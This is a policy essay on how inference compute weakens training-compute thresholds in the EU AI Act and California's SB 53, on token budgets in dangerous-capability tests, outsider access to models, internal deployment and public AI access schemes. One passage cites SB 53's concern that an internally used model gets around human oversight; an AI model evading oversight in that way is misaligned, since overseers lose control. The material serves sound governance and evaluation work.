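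If an ordinary answer costs one cent, spending 10,000 times as much comes to $100. That is too much for everyday questions, but someone with a few important ones might pay it, and the GovAI report points out that this includes some dangerous people. A person looking for help with a chemical or biological weapon needs excellent performance on only a few tasks, so extra inference compute increases the number of models that could be useful to them.

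### How far the exchange rate holds

In an August 2026 essay, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow with MIRI's technical governance team, checked Ord's argument against benchmark results. The essay doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views, but the answer matters to MIRI because it has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The model in Ord's example would be right at that limit.

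Under the essay's exchange rate, 25 times more inference compute makes up for a tenfold cut in training compute. That is about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training, the inverse of Ord's rule (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4). The essay's main example suggests that even less extra inference is needed. To reach the same score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens. Models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many, or 1.2 orders of magnitude more.

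Even that may overstate how much extra computing it takes to rely on inference. A model trained with ten times the compute is typically about three times as large, so it uses about three times as much computing per token. The smaller models in this example may therefore have needed only four or five times as much computing, measured in operations instead of tokens.

The main disagreement is over how far inference compute can substitute for training compute before results plateau. Ord's example works only if the exchange rate holds across four orders of magnitude, while the GPQA comparison covers little more than one. Ruiloba Portilla also found that models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget.

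Models with more training compute are often newer too, so better methods could explain part of their advantage. The essay's cleanest comparison avoids this problem by using two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. OpenAI used about nine times as much compute to train the larger one, and it scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model also gained about five times as much from each extra token. But the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of agents that use tools, so a single exchange rate can't be right for every task.

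Ord had already said that many methods stop helping after a certain point, but expected developers to keep pushing that point back. Later evidence partly supports that expectation, because newer models can usually make use of more tokens than older ones. But those models are among the strongest available. It is much less clear that a model trained with only 10²⁴ operations could make good use of 10,000 times the usual inference compute.

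A model just under a threshold is a more realistic worry. By Ord's rule, a model trained with a fifth of the EU threshold's compute needs only about ten times the inference compute to match one trained at the threshold. Neither side disputes this trade-off for such a small difference in training compute. The thresholds are therefore imprecise by at least a factor of five, even if Ord's more dramatic example never happens.

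Ord has softened his conclusion. His original essay warned that inference scaling could "derail" governance based on training compute, while his GovAI report says it complicates that approach. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models will probably still be above the training-compute threshold.

### Whether the law can adapt

The EU can also treat a model below its threshold like those above it if the European Commission decides that the model is as capable or has as much impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. It can also change the threshold as technology develops.

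California's law has no such route. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to act on them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. A threshold that included inference compute would do badly on both criteria, because the total depends on how much customers use the model later.

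Ord makes the related objection that a threshold based on inference would have to single out dangerous uses, whereas current thresholds single out dangerous models. One compromise would cover all models above 10²⁶ operations, plus those above 10²⁴ that have had further training to reason at length. Regulators would then have to decide how much of that training counts, which is harder than checking whether a model exceeds a set number of operations.

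### Inference during training

So far, users have had to pay for the extra inference compute each time they use it. The GovAI report distinguishes this from inference during training, where a developer pays once. The developer gives a model a lot of inference compute, collects its best answers and trains a new model to produce answers of that quality directly. The developer can then repeat the process with the new model.

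This worked very well for AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The program searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move, and its developers trained its neural network to predict the results of the search. After 40 days the program had a rating of 5,185, while the world's best human players are in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network still had a rating of 3,055, so it kept much of what it had gained from the extra inference.

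It is less clear how well this works for language models, because most questions can't be scored as unambiguously as a game of Go. Ruiloba Portilla found that the conditions for this are in place, since the cost of running one set of benchmarks at a given level of performance has been falling about 73-fold a year, but outside data aren't enough to tell whether developers are running the full loop.

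Extra inference during deployment benefits the customers who can afford it, while extra inference during training benefits everyone who can use the resulting model. Until the model is released, that may be only the developer's staff.

Ord says the EU counts inference during training toward its compute threshold, so a developer that relied heavily on it would probably exceed the threshold. California's text is less clear, because it lists training runs, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" but doesn't mention compute used to generate training data. When lawmakers drafted the EU's Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also generate training data and train small models on the outputs of large ones, and Epoch AI says regulatory frameworks often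 leave out the compute this takes. A small model trained on a strong model's answers can therefore be more capable than its own training compute suggests.

### Tests on small budgets

Testers can also underestimate a model that is well above the threshold if they give it too few tokens.

A developer might promise to add safeguards once a model succeeds at 20% of a set of dangerous cyber tasks. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of the token budget added the same number of percentage points, the model would pass 20% at about 14 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 2 million would report that it was well below the threshold, but an attacker could get it past the threshold for a few dollars per attempt at the prices AISI paid for its own runs.

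Small token budgets also make progress look slower. AISI had estimated from tests with 2.5 million tokens per task that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. For models released in the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. If the same correction applied to the earlier estimate, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months. In that case, a government that planned around 4.7 months could have its defences ready too late.

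AISI is therefore trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. In its main study, AISI counts a task as solved only if the model succeeds in at least two separate attempts, so a single lucky success doesn't count. A tester would raise the token budget until the number of solved tasks stopped growing. If the money ran out first, the result would be only a lower bound on what the model can do.

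AISI hasn't finished working out the method, but *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* uses a similar check on overall scores:

growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2.

Dividing the gain from one doubling of the token budget by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3) gives the gain per tenfold increase. If that is under one percentage point, the curve has roughly levelled off. A model that scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 42% with 10 million is gaining 6.6 points per tenfold increase, so the test ended too early. By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on AISI's shorter cyber tasks at 50 million, so even AISI's unusually large budgets were too small to find the limit.

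Luck can change the check's result. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two successes during the last doubling count as continued growth, but one does not. A firm decision about a model's safety should probably rest on more attempts.

Testers need to measure what a model can do on small budgets as well as large ones. According to AISI's study, results at large budgets indicate what well-resourced actors could achieve, while results at small budgets indicate what a model offers people with little money. A model that can help an attacker for $2 is a different kind of threat from one that needs $200,000, because far more people can afford to use it.

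Testing the whole curve can be expensive. AISI mentions MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on it. At about $1 per million tokens, the rate estimated earlier for an agent running on GPT-6.2 Astra, a run that long would cost about $1,000, and five attempts at each of 100 such tasks would cost about $500,000. AISI suggests saving money by stopping work on tasks whose results are already precise enough, and is also looking for ways to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs.

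### What the rules require of testers

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, though they can also show compliance in other ways. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, 2025).

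Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code's requirements for getting a model's best performance in a test. Developers must use methods that are at least state of the art and that match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects customers to use it. The code's examples include adjusting inference compute, rate limits, tools and fine-tuning.

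That comes close to what AISI recommends, but the summary gives no minimum number of tokens. The right budget depends on which attacker the developer has in mind. A developer who imagines an amateur with a $20 subscription could set a token budget a thousand times smaller than one who imagines a foreign intelligence agency, and both could claim to follow the code.

The Future of Life Institute also compared what eight developers had reported by November 2025. Anthropic used flexible token limits in cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it counted a success if any of five attempts worked. Five attempts raise a 10% chance of success to 41%, so this improves on a single try, though a determined attacker could afford many more.

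SB 53 lets developers design their own tests. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, then summarise the results for each new model above the threshold and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't set a token budget for the tests or require developers to disclose theirs, so readers of a summary may be unable to tell whether the model couldn't do a task or ran out of tokens.

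A safety margin can account for compute budgets larger than a tester can afford. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws on both the EU code and SB 53, includes such margins. In the cyber example, a developer that could only test with 2 million tokens might set its alert threshold at 5% instead of 20%. It would then add safeguards in time, but also add them to some models that would never get much better with more tokens.

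### What outside testers can see and use

Developers have an interest in favourable results, so outside testers provide a useful check, but these testers depend on the developer for access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI paper based mainly on workshops with experts, describes three levels of access.

| Level | What the tester gets | What it allows |
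|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers and basic documentation | Basic checks and a search for vulnerabilities |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, such as the probability of each output token, and often the ability to fine-tune | Better attempts to draw out the model's abilities |
| White-box | The parameters, internal activity, training data and full documentation | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk |

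The EU code commits developers to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Hurel and colleagues found no agreement on what counts as sufficient, and say companies' policies vary widely.

The code also provides for access to versions without the usual safeguards where appropriate, which can greatly change a test's result. With all its safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of OpenAI's advanced cyber requests, compared with 95% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. A tester with only the public model couldn't have told how much of the low figure came from refusals. Both figures are useful, because the public model's shows what an ordinary customer can do, and GPT-5.6-Cyber's comes closer to what an approved user, an employee or a thief could do.

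Some outside testers, such as SecureBio, already get this kind of access. But the three levels describe what a tester can see and change, not how many tokens they can use. A tester with white-box access but little compute could still miss abilities that appear only in long runs.

Testers can be as short of time as of money. Suppose a tester wants five 100-million-token attempts at each of 100 tasks, or 50 billion tokens in total. At a rate limit of 2 million tokens a minute, this would take more than 17 days, but OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. A developer that grants access can therefore still make thorough testing impossible by leaving its ordinary rate limit in place.

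Developers have legitimate reasons to be cautious about giving outsiders access to their models. In 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Black-box access has risks too, because someone can query a model at scale and train a copy on the answers. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk, including stolen login details and access that stays open after a test ends. They argue for matching protections to each kind of access instead of restricting all of it. Google supported the project and staff from AI developers joined the workshops, so the paper's focus on developers' security concerns isn't surprising. Still, the risks are real, and many of the remedies, such as time limits on accounts, are ordinary security practice.

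Many of these risks come from letting a tester see or change the model's internals. A larger token allowance exposes much less. It does make copying the model a danger, but a developer can watch for that when it knows who the tester is. Extra compute for trusted testers therefore seems easier to justify than white-box access, although the developer gives up capacity it could have sold.

Developers can sometimes avoid outside testing. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions from the code's requirement for independent evaluators. A developer can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process, or that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator. Similarity depends partly on benchmark scores, and tests with small token budgets can hide differences between models. Two models that score the same with 1 million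 tokens can score very differently with 50 million, especially if one is newer.

### Which laws reach internal deployment

Outside testers can examine only the models that developers show them, and developers have few legal reasons to show anyone a model that only their own staff use.

The EU AI Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The code of practice does ask developers to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. That helps with models a developer plans to sell, but the developer could argue that the duties never apply to a model it doesn't intend to sell. Ord concludes that companies could make their best models much more capable without outsiders knowing.

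The US executive order of June 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation, but SB 53 goes further. Its transparency reports apply only when a developer makes a model available to others, but it has separate rules for internal use. A large developer's published safety framework must explain how the company

- reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company
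- manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight
- protects the parameters of unreleased models from theft.

The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In the report, the developer must state whether the incident involved internal use.

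These rules cover only part of what an unreleased model can do. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer whose staff have a far better model for mathematics or drug design doesn't have to tell the state about that advantage if it poses no such risk.

The rules also apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the computing a company uses to run a model doesn't count towards that total. The computing behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, wouldn't have brought the model any closer to the threshold.

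The public will learn little from the summaries, which are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual report on safety incidents, but the law doesn't require the report to include the developers' assessments of internal use.

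## Proposals for narrowing the gap

SB 53 also calls for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give more Californians access to AI hardware. This would help with price, but it wouldn't get anyone approved for a restricted model or make a developer release a model it has withheld. Most funded proposals also address price, although some steps to address permission and non-release would probably cost less.

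### Public computing for researchers

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers free time on government supercomputers and donated hardware. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The National Science Foundation (NSF) is now turning the pilot into a lasting programme. It has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which will run a single portal and support users. In August 2026 NSF also announced a $100 million programme for state and regional AI hubs. NAIRR still has no permanent basis in law, though MeriTalk reports that a bipartisan group of senators has reintroduced a bill to provide one.

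Applying is fairly simple. Applicants submit a proposal of less than three pages, which at least two reviewers assess in a roughly monthly round (NAIRR Pilot, 2025). They must work through an eligible organisation in the United States but usually needn't be US citizens. The programme also offers credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026). A chemist at a US university might therefore get free use of a strong model for the battery question, provided the project had an AI component.

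The amounts are small by industry standards. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's initial hardware was equivalent to about 5,000 H100 chips. AI projects could use it only part of the time, for a total of about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 1.2 million H100-hours at the speed per chip that these figures imply. The cloud company Voltage Park has promised another million H100-hours, according to NSF.

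If 900 teams shared those 2.2 million hours equally, each would get about 2,400, or one chip for 100 days. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, each share would be worth about $6,000, the same as a year of ChatGPT's $500-a-month plan. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied all 2.2 million hours in less than 80 minutes.

This is only a rough guide to what a team received. It omits resources added after April 2024, but seven-eighths of the initial capacity came from Summit, a supercomputer due to close that October.

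The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of large technology companies, objected that the original NAIRR proposal would have amounted to one or a few contracts with big cloud companies. It added that distributing computing power doesn't by itself change the market that concentrated it. The pilot initially avoided such contracts by using federal and academic machines, though more than 25 private partners now take part. The institute seems right about the market, but a programme can help a university laboratory without reforming it.

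CalCompute, California's proposed public cloud platform, is still being planned. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, calls for the platform to be fully owned and to have staff to run it, but takes effect only once the state funds it. The state left the project out of its budget in May, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). An independent group then formed the planning consortium itself, with the Government Operations Agency's approval, and expects to report by 1 January 2027.

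In November the agency proposed funding CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees AI developers pay to independent verification organisations. That seems an odd choice, because it would make outside testing more expensive when the agency wants more of it. A 10% surcharge on $50 million of fees would also raise only $5 million.

India subsidises computing time instead of giving it away. By late 2025, the government's IndiaAI Mission was offering more than 38,000 chips for about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour each. At that rate, 2,400 hours on one chip would cost under $2,000. The subsidy can reach start-ups as well as academics, but a student without a grant still has to find the money.

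### Subsidised subscriptions

Universities can get low prices by buying subscriptions in bulk. California State University renewed its ChatGPT Edu contract in May 2026 for $13 million a year, according to KWINE's *The California State University system is renewing its contract with OpenAI* (2026). The contract covers more than 470,000 students and 63,000 staff, at about $24 a year per eligible person.

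The table compares this with Cal State's earlier contract, as reported by LAist, and with two figures for the separate University of California system. The UC figures come from inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) and UC Davis.

| Plan | Terms | Cost per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cal State, 2025–26 | $15 million for 500,000 users | $30 |
| Cal State, renewed contract | $13 million for about 533,000 users | $24 |
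| University of California, previous contract | At least $10 a month per user | At least $120 |
| UC Davis, renewed contract | Annual licence for faculty or staff | $144 |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 a month | $240 |

Cal State pays $24, a tenth of the Plus price, but that would buy only about a quarter of a 100-million-token run on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI can offer that price without a large loss only if most people use the service little or face tight limits. UC Davis got a 40% price cut, but its new contract includes daily usage limits and a weekly credit allotment, so it may also be getting less compute.

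Two professors at Chico State, Nik Janos and Zach Justus, defended the Cal State contract in an opinion piece described by Local News Matters (2026). They argued that without it, some students would have to use the limited free version, which has weaker data protection. The argument about limits has been somewhat weaker since August, when OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats. But the free model is still less capable than the one subscribers get, and the concern about data still applies.

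The main objection is that Cal State is buying something many people there don't want. Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) reports that majorities of the students and faculty surveyed there were sceptical of AI's benefits for education. If they are right, the money could do more good elsewhere. But without the contract, students who can afford a subscription could still buy one. Cal State could try to pay only for people who ask for a licence, which would save money if OpenAI kept the price per person low.

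Some colleges want to stop depending on one company. California's community colleges have asked the state for $21 million to develop their own AI network, which they say would cost a "fraction" of the price of commercial services. Their claim is plausible for everyday questions, which a cheap open-weight model can answer, but less so for long agent runs.

Companies also subsidise access. California's state agencies can buy Claude at half price, and in November 2025 OpenAI began offering Indian users a free year of ChatGPT Go. Such offers can reach far more people than a research programme. However, Go now has the same main chat model as the free plan, so a free year would do little to improve users' answers. To narrow the capability gap, a national plan would have to include a stronger model than the free plan does.

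The company can also end the offer. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) notes that Alibaba withdrew the free version of its coding tool Qwen Code in April 2026. A government that negotiates a national plan could ask for several years' notice of any change, though it would probably pay more for that.

### Publicly funded open models

Tan and colleagues argue that governments should pay to run open models as well as to train them, because a free model doesn't help people who can't afford to run it. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), also distinguishes an open licence from real access, and recommends a public computing strategy that covers inference and fine-tuning. No AI system has yet gained formal recognition under the international standard for digital public goods.

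One early attempt is the non-profit Public AI Inference Utility, which uses donated computing in several countries to let people run public models such as Switzerland's Apertus for free. Another is the US National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers study the internals of open-weight models on shared machines, so they don't need their own hardware.

Training is the more expensive part. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, has received more than 10 million GPU-hours on four publicly funded supercomputers. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have supplied that much computing in about six hours. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the consortium's models are still unremarkable beside those of DeepSeek or Qwen. They also say that earlier European projects, each working on its own language, split public computing too finely for any of them to train a frontier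 model.

Tan and colleagues argue that public models are worth funding even when companies give away better ones, because companies can stop doing so and commercial models may neglect some languages. Sweden's GPT-SW3, for example, began as a response to ChatGPT's poor Swedish. Tan and colleagues also cite GPS and the Hubble telescope to counter the criticism that public projects are slow and wasteful, but these comparisons are weak because neither project had to compete with companies that released something better every few months. Their suggestion that governments attach conditions to the AI services they already buy is more convincing.

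Several of these researchers work for organisations that promote public AI. The case for public inference doesn't depend on public training, because a government could run a strong open-weight model from a private developer. At AISI's estimated prices, giving a million people one 100-million-token run each would cost $46 million with GLM-5.2 or $1.2 million with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. Public training makes most sense for neglected languages and as insurance in case private developers stop releasing their models.

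### Fairer rules for vetted access

None of this spending helps a security firm that a developer has turned away. Anthropic's October rules partly meet Hurel's objection to tiers without public criteria or recourse. Fuller rules would also require the company to explain each refusal and let someone outside it hear appeals.

An access programme can be more open about its decisions. NAIRR, for example, publishes each successful project leader's name and affiliation, the project's abstract and the resources it received. A cyber programme probably shouldn't publish names, because attackers would learn whose accounts to steal. It could still publish how many organisations applied and how many succeeded, broken down by country and size, which would show whether small defenders and those in poorer countries were getting access.

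Developers may fear that explaining refusals would teach attackers how to get approved. They could give the general reason, such as too little evidence of security work, and keep the signs of suspected misuse confidential. An independent reviewer could see both.

Appeals would let in some attackers as well as honest defenders. In the earlier example of 100,000 applicants, reviewers with a 5% error rate admit 5 of the 100 attackers and reject about 5,000 honest defenders. If all the rejected applicants appeal, and a second group of reviewers makes independent mistakes at the same rate, about 4,750 more defenders get in, along with about 5 more attackers. At two hours each, the appeals would take six full-time reviewers about a year.

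That trade looks good for a tier that only permits malware analysis, where a few extra attackers gain little, but much worse for one that permits writing exploits against power grids.

Developers could also reserve places for small defenders and for national incident-response teams in poorer countries. These places would need to come with credits, because a volunteer project can afford only one or two runs of a model like Mythos Preview. Export controls could also end this access, as they did for every foreign user of Mythos 5 in June. Developers can't promise access that the US government may forbid, so the government would need to exempt such teams in advance.

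### Telling users what they received

Disclosing how an answer was produced helps people judge how far to trust the model they have, though it doesn't give them a better one. Each answer could include the model's name, the thinking level, the number of tokens used, and whether the system had switched to a weaker model. API customers already choose the model and pay for each token, so developers have most of this information.

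With a label, the people with weaker agents in Project Deal would have known that a stronger model existed. Similarly, according to Tan and colleagues, researchers often can't verify which version of a model they are testing or whether it matches the one customers use.

A token count can mislead because a model may use many tokens when it is stuck. For most people, the model's name and a warning about any automatic switch would be enough, with the count available to those who want it. Developers might worry that disclosing the count would help competitors, but it reveals much less than the reasoning itself, which OpenAI could keep hidden.

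The label should go to the agent's own user, not to the other side in a negotiation. A seller who could see that a buyer had a weak agent might hold out for a higher price.

### Using a model before its release

Public computing can't help when a developer doesn't release a model, because the developer still has the only copy. A law could force developers to release models sooner, but they would then have less time for safety testing.

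Developers could offer answers instead of access, as OpenAI did for the First Proof challenge. They could do this regularly, with an outside panel choosing the problems. OpenAI's October results cost an estimated $100 to $1,000 each. At that rate, a thousand problems would cost $100,000 to $1 million, which OpenAI could easily afford.

Researchers may not want to show unpublished ideas to a company working in the same field, especially after the dispute over the Navier–Stokes drafts, so the panel could start with published problems. That would help less with original research, but it would let outsiders ask the model their own questions months before its release.

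### Widening access without helping attackers

Some proposals hardly increase the risk of misuse. A Cal State licence gives students a model that anyone can buy, with the usual safeguards. A panel that chooses mathematics problems can refuse any with an obvious military use, and nobody outside the company can redirect the model to other work.

Open models become riskier to release as they become more powerful. In a foreword to the United Nations University report, two Asian Development Bank officials warn that requiring developers to open all their training data and parameters could make misuse easier. Tan and colleagues say that open models are often less safe than closed ones, partly because volunteers and underfunded organisations can't sustain the necessary safety work. A developer also can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

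A public service that runs AI models can block dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who abuse it. If a model's parameters are already public, such a service helps people without hardware and gives little to attackers who have their own. But the service would have to monitor some requests, so a law firm with confidential files might reasonably refuse to use it.

In cybersecurity, harmless uses are harder to separate from harmful ones because defenders and attackers can make the same request. Products like Claude Security avoid much of this problem because customers can't direct the model themselves. Defenders who need to direct it would still need a fair way to apply for access.

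More accurate safeguards would also widen access. If Anthropic can train Fable 5's classifiers to recognise harmless questions about battery chemistry, chemists who ask them will get the model they paid for, without giving attackers any advantage.
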